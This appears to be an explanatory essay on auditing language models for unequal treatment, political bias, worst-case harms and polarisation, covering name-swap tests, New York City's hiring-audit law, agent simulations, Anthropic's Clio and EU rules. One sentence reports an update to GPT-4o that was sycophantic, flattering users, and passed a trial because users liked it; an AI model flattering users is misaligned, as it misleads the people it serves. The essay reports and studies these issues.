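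Across random requests, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% of pairs, but it varied widely between tasks. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate on stories, for example, was above 2%. With GPT-4o mini, stereotypes were about twice as common when the name was in ChatGPT's memory of earlier chats as when it was in a profile the user had written.

The researchers also had GPT-4o rate the quality of GPT-4o mini's responses on nine criteria, including accuracy and clarity. They found no statistically significant gap between genders or races.

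A stereotype rate below 0.1% may be harmless, or its effects may add up over hundreds of millions of users. Eloundou and colleagues say they couldn't determine the real-world effects of the differences they found.

### Differences that no pair reveals

Some differences are too slight to identify in a single pair of responses, so the researchers showed the grader seven requests at a time, each with one response from each group, and asked for differences that occurred more than once. The grader then merged the duplicates and turned each difference into a question, such as "Which response uses simpler language?" It answered each question for pairs based on 100,000 requests for ChatGPT as a whole and up to 20,000 for each task. The researchers kept only the differences that were too consistent to be chance, using a stricter threshold because testing many questions produces more chance findings.

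With GPT-4o mini, the response to the woman used simpler language in 52.1% of pairs, where 50% would mean no difference. The response to the man included more context in 51.4%. In stories, the response to the woman was more likely to use female pronouns for the main character (52.7%). Differences this small take thousands of comparisons to establish. Not all of these differences are harmful, since a woman who asks for a story may well prefer a heroine.

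These findings depend on the grader, so the researchers compared its judgements with the average judgements of a varied group of people.

| What the grader and people judged | Correlation (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|
| Harmful gender stereotypes | 0.86 |
| Harmful stereotypes, Asian and white names | 0.75 |
| Harmful stereotypes, black and white names | 0.67 |
| Harmful stereotypes, Hispanic and white names | 0.34 |
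| Which response uses more technical terms | 0.67 |
| Which response uses simpler language | 0.48 |

The result on simpler language is weakly supported. In one pair of responses, the grader rated the first as simpler with complete certainty, while a slight majority of people chose the second. Eloundou and colleagues describe this part of the work as a proof of concept.

The grader generally found fewer harmful stereotypes about race than about gender. This evidence is weak for Hispanic names, because the grader and the human raters often disagreed about which pairs were stereotypical. Ratings from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B correlated better with human ratings on Hispanic names (0.69), so a different grader might have produced a different result. These comparisons were small, with only 50 pairs for gender, so the correlations are uncertain.

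Names are also rough proxies for groups. A first name can suggest gender, race, religion and age at once, and the audit covered only two genders and four racial groups, using names drawn largely from American sources. A bigger problem is that changing the name leaves the request the same, whereas real people write differently and ask for different things. A study by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, cited by Eloundou and colleagues, found that GPT-4 gave less accurate answers to users whose profiles described them as less educated or less proficient in English. A model could treat Emily and Lakisha identically and still give these users worse answers.

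### The same request from the left and the right

Developers can also swap the politics of a request. One user asks for an essay in favour of the Democrats' health policy, and another asks for one in favour of the Republicans'. If the first gets three detailed paragraphs and the second gets a few bullet points, the model isn't even-handed, although either answer might seem acceptable by itself.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 such pairs on 150 topics. The grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged whether the two responses were similarly helpful, detailed and well supported. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. The models had different settings and background instructions, which can affect the scores, and newer models may behave differently.

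Anthropic used one of its own models to grade both its models and its competitors', so it checked for bias by having GPT-5 grade a sample. The two graders agreed on 92% of pairs, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85%. But according to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair in which one response was polite and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked, while Claude marked such pairs as uneven. The gap between the graders was largest for Llama 4, so its low score partly depends on what counts as even-handed.

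OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) starts from scores on single responses. OpenAI wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions of each question ranging from angrily liberal through neutral to angrily conservative. An LLM grader scored each response for faults such as presenting political opinions as the model's own or amplifying the user's anger. OpenAI's GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors. OpenAI also compared the average scores for the five versions. Angry questions produced the most bias, and angry liberal ones produced more than angry conservative ones. A grader can spot an unrequested opinion in one response, but finding this asymmetry required comparing the versions.

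OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most requests have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political requests could be much higher. If one request in 100 were political, that rate could be as high as 1%.

Even-handedness doesn't prevent polarisation either. A chatbot that writes an equally fierce essay for each side would do well on Anthropic's main measure, but each user would read only the essay she asked for. Anthropic therefore also measured how often responses acknowledged opposing views. Claude Opus 4.1 did so most often, in 46% of its responses. Both companies focused on American politics. Anthropic tested only single replies, so its results don't show whether a model stays even-handed through a long conversation.

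### Averages that hide the worst cases

All these scores are averages, and an average can hide rare but severe failures. Suppose one model gets a harm score of 0.5 on each of 100 prompts, while another scores 0 on 95 prompts and 10 on the other five. Both average 0.5, but the second model's score on its worst five prompts is 20 times as high as any of the first model's scores.

*SHARP* therefore reports both the average over its 901 prompts and the average over the worst 5%, which is about 45 prompts. For each response, it combines its graders' ratings into four scores between 0 and 1, for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable information, and then turns these into one number:

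risk = −ln[(1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)(1 − h₃)(1 − h₄)]

Four scores of 0.2 give a risk of about 0.9, and four scores of 0.8 give about 6.4. The number is useful for comparing models, but it isn't the probability that someone will come to harm.

| Model | Average risk | Average over the worst 5% of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.16 | 1.69 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.45 | 3.78 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.46 | 3.50 |
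| GPT-4o | 0.75 | 4.52 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.15 | 8.40 |

For the 11 models in the study, the worst prompts were roughly four to 11 times as bad as the average. According to the abstract, models with similar averages can also differ more than twofold in their worst cases, but the published figures don't support this. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro have nearly the same average, and their worst cases differ by only 8%. The models rank in the same order by worst case as by average, except that these two swap places. The average was therefore a good guide to which models in this study were safer, but not to how severe their failures could be.

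*SHARP* also doesn't measure gaps between groups. Its fairness score covers signs of unequal treatment within one response, and the paper explicitly leaves fairness across a population out of scope. The worst 5% refers to prompts, which needn't involve the people the model serves worst. To find those people, a developer would need to calculate results separately for each group.

### Counting who gets an interview

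When a system helps to decide who gets something, such as a job interview, auditors can count the outcomes for each group. The usual measure in hiring is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate / the selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose a tool selects 30 of 100 applicants from one group and 20 of 100 from another. The second group's impact ratio is 0.20 / 0.30, or about 0.67. Each of the 80 rejections in that group may still look reasonable by itself.

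Under the four-fifths rule, US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, so the tool in this example would fail. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) stress that the rule isn't the legal standard for discrimination, and that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission calls it "merely a rule of thumb".

The four-fifths rule, which flags a group whose selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate, is crude, partly because it ignores the number of applicants. If a tool selects 30 of 100 people in one group and 20 of 100 in another, it fails the rule, but a gap that large would arise by chance about 10% of the time. With 10,000 people in each group, selection rates of 30% and 27% would pass with a ratio of 0.9, even though chance would be a very unlikely explanation for the gap. The rule is also lenient when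 most people are selected. Rates of 95% and 80% pass with a ratio of 0.84, even though the tool rejects the second group four times as often.

### New York City's hiring audits

In July 2023, New York City became the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring tools. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) lets employers screen candidates with an automated tool only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. Employers must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The audit must report impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. But the law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool.

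The ratio is unstable for small groups. In the city's worked example, the tool selects seven of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.789. Selecting one more would have raised it to 0.90. The rules let auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which avoids unstable figures, but then nobody checks how the tool treats these women.

If a tool gives scores, the audit compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Employers may use the scores differently, for example by interviewing only the top ten applicants. If 100 men and 100 women apply and half of each group scores above the median, the impact ratio is a perfect 1, even if the ten people interviewed are all men.

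Gerchick and colleagues collected 116 audits from the law's first 16 months and judged them inadequate as evaluations of bias. Many had missing demographic data, which can change the result. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.9, but 30 more applicants didn't state their sex. If all 30 were women and the tool selected five of them, the true ratio would be 0.77. After allowing for missing data, the researchers found that many tools could violate the four-fifths rule.

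Some audits also pooled data that the researchers couldn't separate. Pooling can hide discrimination. If one employer's tool selects half of the men and a quarter of the women, and another's does the reverse, the combined selection rates for men and women can be equal.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers. Only 18 had posted audit results, according to SHRM, a human resources association. The published results looked good, with 96% of the impact ratios above 0.8. But employers with bad results could have stopped using the tool or decided that the law didn't apply to them, so these ratios are poor evidence about hiring tools in general.

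The missing audits don't prove that employers broke the law. The law covers only tools that decide alone, count for more than any other factor, or overrule other conclusions, and employers largely judge for themselves whether their tools qualify. An employer that gives a tool's score the same weight as an interview could reasonably claim to be exempt. An outsider therefore can't tell whether an employer without an audit is breaking the law or not covered by it, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

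The city has struggled with the same problem. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the agency that enforces the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the agency's handling of complaints and its compliance reviews. According to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a company blog post, the agency had found one problem among 32 companies, while the state's auditors found at least 17. The agency had particular trouble when employers didn't disclose that they used AI, according to the Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025).

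Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions, as well as requiring employers to give notice of AI use (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

### Conflicting measures and unknown causes

Even with complete data and full compliance, people can disagree about which gap matters. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a job, and 50 in the first group and 30 in the second are qualified. A perfectly accurate tool selects all 80 qualified applicants for an interview, whichever group they belong to, and rejects everyone else, but the second group's impact ratio is 0.6. To equalise the selection rates, the tool would have to reject qualified people from the first group or accept unqualified people from the second.

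Someone has to choose between these measures, and collecting more data won't settle which to use. Deciding who is qualified is also hard, because an employer's records of successful staff may reflect earlier discrimination. Eloundou and colleagues cite Anthis and colleagues, who go further and argue that a fair language model is impossible.

A gap also doesn't show what caused it. Suppose an employer has two vacancies, and its tool selects 40% of applicants for the first and 10% for the second, regardless of sex. If 80 men and 20 women apply for the first, and 20 men and 80 women apply for the second, the tool selects 34 of the 100 men and 16 of the 100 women. The impact ratio is 0.47, although the tool selects men and women at the same rate for each job. The cause might be which jobs people apply for, how the employer advertises them, or which job is harder to get.

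Swapping names can help separate these causes. If an auditor changes only the name on an application and the tool's decision changes systematically, the name caused the change. But this test would miss a tool that marks down career breaks, which are more common among women, because the break stays on the application whatever the name. The impact ratio could reveal the resulting gap between women and men, so auditors have good reason to use both.

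Eloundou and colleagues review tests from 2023 and 2024 of language models making such decisions, and the results are mixed. Tamkin and colleagues found that a model gave women about 34% higher odds of a favourable decision, so a woman would have a 57% chance where a man had 50%. Haim and colleagues found systematic discrimination against women and minorities, while Morehouse and colleagues found that GPT-4's stereotypes had little effect on how it evaluated cover letters. An employer therefore can't infer from one model's results how another will treat applicants, or even which group it will favour.

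## What can be measured before release, and who can measure it afterwards?

An auditor can test a model for unfairness before release by swapping the names in a thousand job applications, because the test needs only the model's outputs. Polarisation is harder to test before release because a chatbot may take months of use to change how supporters of two parties feel about each other.

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* divides evaluation into three levels: capability, human interaction and systemic impact. For a chatbot that discusses politics, they might look like this:

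| Level | Example question | When a developer can answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Does it write more contemptuously about one party? | Before release |
| Human interaction | Does someone who talks to it become colder towards the other party? | Before release, for short periods |
| Systemic impact | Do the parties' supporters become more hostile once millions of people use it? | Mostly after release |

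Developers can work on all three levels at once, but most of the available safety tests the researchers collected in October 2023 were at the capability level. The researchers accept that direct effects on society may be unknown until after release, and suggest using forecasts, pilot studies and simulations to get early evidence.

### Volunteers first, then some of the users

The most direct test before release is a trial that randomly assigns volunteers to the new model or the old one. In *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out that people may rate a tool highly just because it is new, and that results from small studies may not hold for a larger, more varied public. They also give one week as an example of a long-term study, but polarisation may take much longer.

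Trials of harmful effects also raise an ethical problem. Researchers who suspect that a chatbot makes people hostile or dependent have to expose volunteers to that harm to measure it. They can stop early if volunteers show signs of harm, but the earlier they stop, the less they learn about lasting effects.

Staged release gives the model to a small share of users before everyone else. If the developer picks those users at random, comparing them with the users still waiting is a field experiment. The comparison is much weaker if the early users sign up out of enthusiasm, because they already differ from other users.

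A staged release has the advantage of size. If 1% of 50 million users get the new model, and those 500,000 people have just one conversation each, a failure that happens once in 100,000 conversations would occur about five times. But a stage that lasts a month can't reveal a change that takes a year. A developer could look for slower changes by keeping a small random group on the old model long after the general release. That group would still live among people who use the new model, so the comparison would miss much of the interference between the two groups.

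The developer also has to measure the right thing. OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o passed a trial with a small share of users because those users liked it.

### A simulated society that depends on its instructions

Simulation seems to avoid these problems. Researchers have language models play social media users and watch how they interact, without exposing anyone to harm. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) attributes the interest in this method partly to ethical concerns about large experiments on real platforms and partly to platforms' restrictions on access to their data.

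Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026), in *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, tested how much such a simulation depends on the descriptions of its users. They built 500 agents from real people's answers to the 2020 American National Election Studies, a large political survey. Each agent had a "persona", a text listing traits such as its age, religion, interests and ideology. The persona described the agent as hating any group that the respondent had rated 10 or below on a feeling thermometer, and as loving any group rated 90 or above.

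The agents used a copy of Twitter. At each step, one agent read ten posts and could repost one, share a news headline with a comment, or do nothing. If it reposted something, it then read the author's short public biography and decided whether to follow them. After 5,000 steps, the researchers measured how divided the network was:

E-I index = (ties between parties − ties within parties) / (all ties)

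The index is −1 if nobody follows anyone from the other party, and 0 if half of all ties cross party lines. In a real Twitter network of US legislators, 21.5% of ties crossed party lines, so the index was about −0.57.

The researchers then removed political statements from the personas one layer at a time and left the platform unchanged. Even the most reduced personas kept the agent's ideology and the issues it considered important.

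| Statements removed from the personas | Gap in warmth between the agent's own party and the other | Ties between parties |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 15 points larger than in the survey | Almost none |
| Loves and hates | About the same as in the survey | Still almost none |
| Also the party the agent supports | Smaller than in the survey | Republicans close to the real figure, Democrats below it |
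| Also how the agent voted | Smaller than in the survey | Both parties close to the real figure |

A few sentences in the agents' instructions determined whether the simulated society was almost completely segregated or fairly mixed. Removing those sentences only from the public biographies made little difference, which suggests that the agents divided themselves because of what their own instructions told them to be. The pattern held for other language models and for a second way of ranking the feed.

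Michailidis and colleagues suspect that the problem comes from turning survey answers into instructions. People can give their view of a party in a survey even if they never otherwise think about it, but an agent that reads "You hate Donald Trump" before every decision has no reason to consider anything else. Adding a love or hatred of soccer to each persona did not reduce the political division.

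No version matched all the real figures. The personas that reproduced the survey's warmth ratings produced a segregated network, and those that produced a realistic network were too warm towards the other party. A researcher who checked only one figure could have called either version realistic. The real figures were also imperfect, because they came from legislators and from people who follow politicians on Twitter, who are probably more partisan than most users.

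Simulations can also understate conflict. According to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), simulated discussions often drift towards consensus when the models have been trained to be agreeable assistants. Researchers therefore can't correct the results by assuming that simulations always exaggerate conflict.

### Realistic answers and wrong effects

A defender of simulation could reply that a developer only needs to compare two chatbots, so if the simulated people are too partisan in both conditions, the error might cancel out. It does if the error is the same in both. Suppose a chatbot raises real people's warmth towards the other party from 40 to 42. A simulation that gives 50 and 52 is ten points too high each time but gets the size of the effect right. One that gives 40 and 39 is much closer to the real answers but shows warmth falling when it actually rose.

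Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested this with an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries had seen either one of 11 messages about climate change or no message. Three language models received each participant's profile and predicted that person's beliefs, support for climate policies and actions, on scales from 0 to 100. The researchers compared the models with two simple regressions fitted to the real data.

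| Average error (points out of 100) | Language models | Regressions |
|---|---|---|
| Individual answers | 24.3 to 26.1 | 23.0 to 23.7 |
| Effects of the messages | 8.7 to 9.4 | 4.3 to 4.4 |

The simulated answers were nearly as accurate as the regressions' answers, but the errors in the effects were about twice as large. An average error of nine points would obscure the two-point change in warmth measured in the field experiment on X. The errors were largest for actions, so predictions about attitudes may be somewhat more accurate.

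When the researchers gave the models examples from similar respondents, individual answers became more accurate overall, but the error in the effects grew in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. Claude 3 Haiku's error for actions rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. The models also seemed to overstate how closely people's actions match their beliefs. The correlation between belief and action was 0.11 among real participants and 0.39 among GPT-4o mini's simulated participants.

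The comparison is a little unfair to the language models, because the regressions were fitted to real responses, which a developer doesn't have before release. The three models were also small and are now old, so better ones might make smaller errors. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) gives a more favourable summary of earlier research, in which simulations often come close to human results and may predict the direction of an effect correctly but not its strength. That could be enough to choose which of ten designs to test on people first.

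Simulation isn't enough to replace the test. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes a common approach, "validate-then-simulate", in which researchers show that a model reproduces known human results and then use it where no human results exist. But nobody has yet measured the effect of using a new chatbot for months, so a simulation that reproduces short experiments on climate messages offers little assurance about that effect.

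One compromise is to study real people's reactions in a simulated society. *Understanding Online Polarization Through Human-Agent Interaction in a Synthetic LLM-Based Social Network* (2025) describes a network of artificial users, each with an opinion between −1 and 1, built to study how people interact with them.

### Finding patterns without reading the conversations

After release, the company has records of what people actually asked and what the model answered. Reading them would invade users' privacy, and there are far too many. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe Anthropic's way of analysing them:

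1. A language model summarises each conversation, for example by its topic, and leaves out private details.
2. The system turns the summaries into lists of numbers and groups similar ones.
3. It discards groups with too few conversations or too few different accounts.
4. A language model writes a title and description for each remaining group.
5. Another check removes descriptions that still contain private information, and analysts see only what is left.

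The researchers tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations they had generated on known topics. It assigned 94% of them to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so a company can afford to do this regularly.

By evaluating conversations in aggregate, Clio can find distributional harms in real use that no single conversation reveals. In one case, many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, so an annotator who read one would have had no reason to object. Anthropic noticed the accounts because of the size of the group and, after investigating, removed them for coordinated abuse.

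The investigation was possible because Anthropic relaxes some of Clio's privacy protections when it looks for violations. It keeps small groups, skips the final privacy check, and lets a few authorised employees trace results to individual accounts. Even the ordinary version of Clio may not be completely private. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), which studies how to extract private information from such systems, gives a group of fewer than 50 chats as an example of one too small to keep. A cut-off like that protects people, but it would also hide a group of 30 conversations in which speakers of a minority language received worse advice.

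Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge larger gaps. Clio analyses what people write to Claude but not what they do afterwards, so it can't show whether someone who asked about an election later fell out with a neighbour. It also has no data on the neighbour, who may never have used a chatbot. It doesn't cover other companies' models, so someone who discusses politics with ChatGPT and writes code with Claude would appear in it only as a programmer. The published results also exclude Anthropic's business customers.

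Privacy rules also limit how long researchers can follow anyone. Sharma and colleagues used Clio for their study of disempowerment, but could analyse only one conversation at a time. If a user's opinions hardened over 50 conversations, the researchers would see 50 separate, fairly ordinary exchanges. To measure polarisation, a company would need to survey consenting users repeatedly and link their answers to the model they had used.

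### Who gets to look?

Companies are in the best position to measure these effects after release because they have the records and can assign users to different versions of a model. But they also decide which questions to ask and which results to publish. Tamkin and colleagues mention that competition discourages companies from releasing usage data even when the public would benefit.

Independent researchers can collect data without asking companies for permission by recruiting volunteers to install a browser extension, as several teams have done to study social media feeds. An extension could also record the same person's conversations with several companies' chatbots, which none of those companies can do. But volunteers are few and may not be typical users, and an extension on a computer misses what people do on their phones.

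The law can require companies to investigate their effects on society and to let others check. The European Union's Digital Services Act (2022) applies its strictest rules to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These services must assess their "systemic risks" at least once a year and before introducing features likely to have a critical impact. The risks include negative effects on fundamental rights, such as freedom from discrimination, and on civic discourse and elections. The Act doesn't prescribe a measure of polarisation, so a company can report on civic discourse without surveying anyone.

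Companies must also reduce the risks they find, pay for an independent audit each year and publish a report. The first reports appeared in late 2024. The DSA Civil Society Coordination Group, a coalition of organisations that track the law, complained that the reports contained little data and did not adequately cover risks from the platforms' own design.

The Act could help outsiders measure these effects better, because it lets researchers apply through a national regulator for internal data to study systemic risks. Detailed rules for this took effect in October 2025. Applicants must belong to a research organisation and be independent of commercial interests. The Act does not let them assign users to different versions of a service, so they will often have to infer effects from observational data. It was written for platforms and search engines, and covers a chatbot only to the extent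 that the chatbot counts as one of these.

The EU's AI Act (2024) covers the models themselves. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show they comply with the law. Under the code, companies should assess the systemic risks of their most capable models before release, report the results to the EU's AI Office, keep monitoring afterwards and give independent evaluators access. Under the Act's original timetable, the European Commission could enforce the legal duties behind the code from August 2026.

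The code names four risks that companies must always assess: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control over AI, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Harmful manipulation concerns the strategic distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale, which fits a propaganda campaign better than a chatbot that gradually makes its users more hostile without anyone intending it. Companies must also consider other risks to fundamental rights and to society as a whole, but they have more freedom to decide which are serious enough to assess in full.

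### Can a change in society be traced to one model?

A company could object that none of this would prove its model responsible. Elections, news and rival chatbots all affect how people feel about each other, and a trend that starts when a model comes out may have another cause. Sharma and colleagues faced this problem when they studied conversations that users had rated. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025, around the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. The researchers don't attribute the rise to either model, because different people may have started to submit ratings or users may have come to trust AI more.

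Even within one product, the model may not be the cause of a harm. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) describes a hypothetical mental health chatbot that a company provides for its staff. An employee writes that he feels overwhelmed. A database adds his recent messages about deadlines and late nights, another firm's software classifies the case as a crisis, and a language model responds as if it were one. His passing complaint ends in a formal report to his employer, although each component may have passed its own tests.

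Testing the language model alone would miss this escalation, and testing the whole product might reveal it without showing which component caused it. Usually no single company can inspect all the components. Neumann and Singh therefore want auditors to trace how data changes as it passes from one component to the next. They offer a research agenda rather than a tested method, and the cascades they describe pass through software and companies, not from one citizen to another. But a model that did well on annotators' judgements may behave differently once other firms have added instructions, filters and stored information about users.

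The objection is right about trends, but a company can contribute to a change without being its only cause. By keeping a random group of users on the old model, the company could separate the new model's effect on its users from everything else that changed that year. It couldn't isolate the model's effects on other people this way.

The result of such an experiment also depends on what people use instead. If a company withdrew its chatbot from a random group, many of them would switch to a competitor's. If all the chatbots flattered users' political views equally, the experiment would find no effect, whichever company ran it, even if chatbots together were making people more hostile. A company can measure the effect of its own design choices by comparing versions of its model. Measuring the effect of chatbots in general would take an experiment in which some people agree to use none, and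 no single company has much reason to pay for that.
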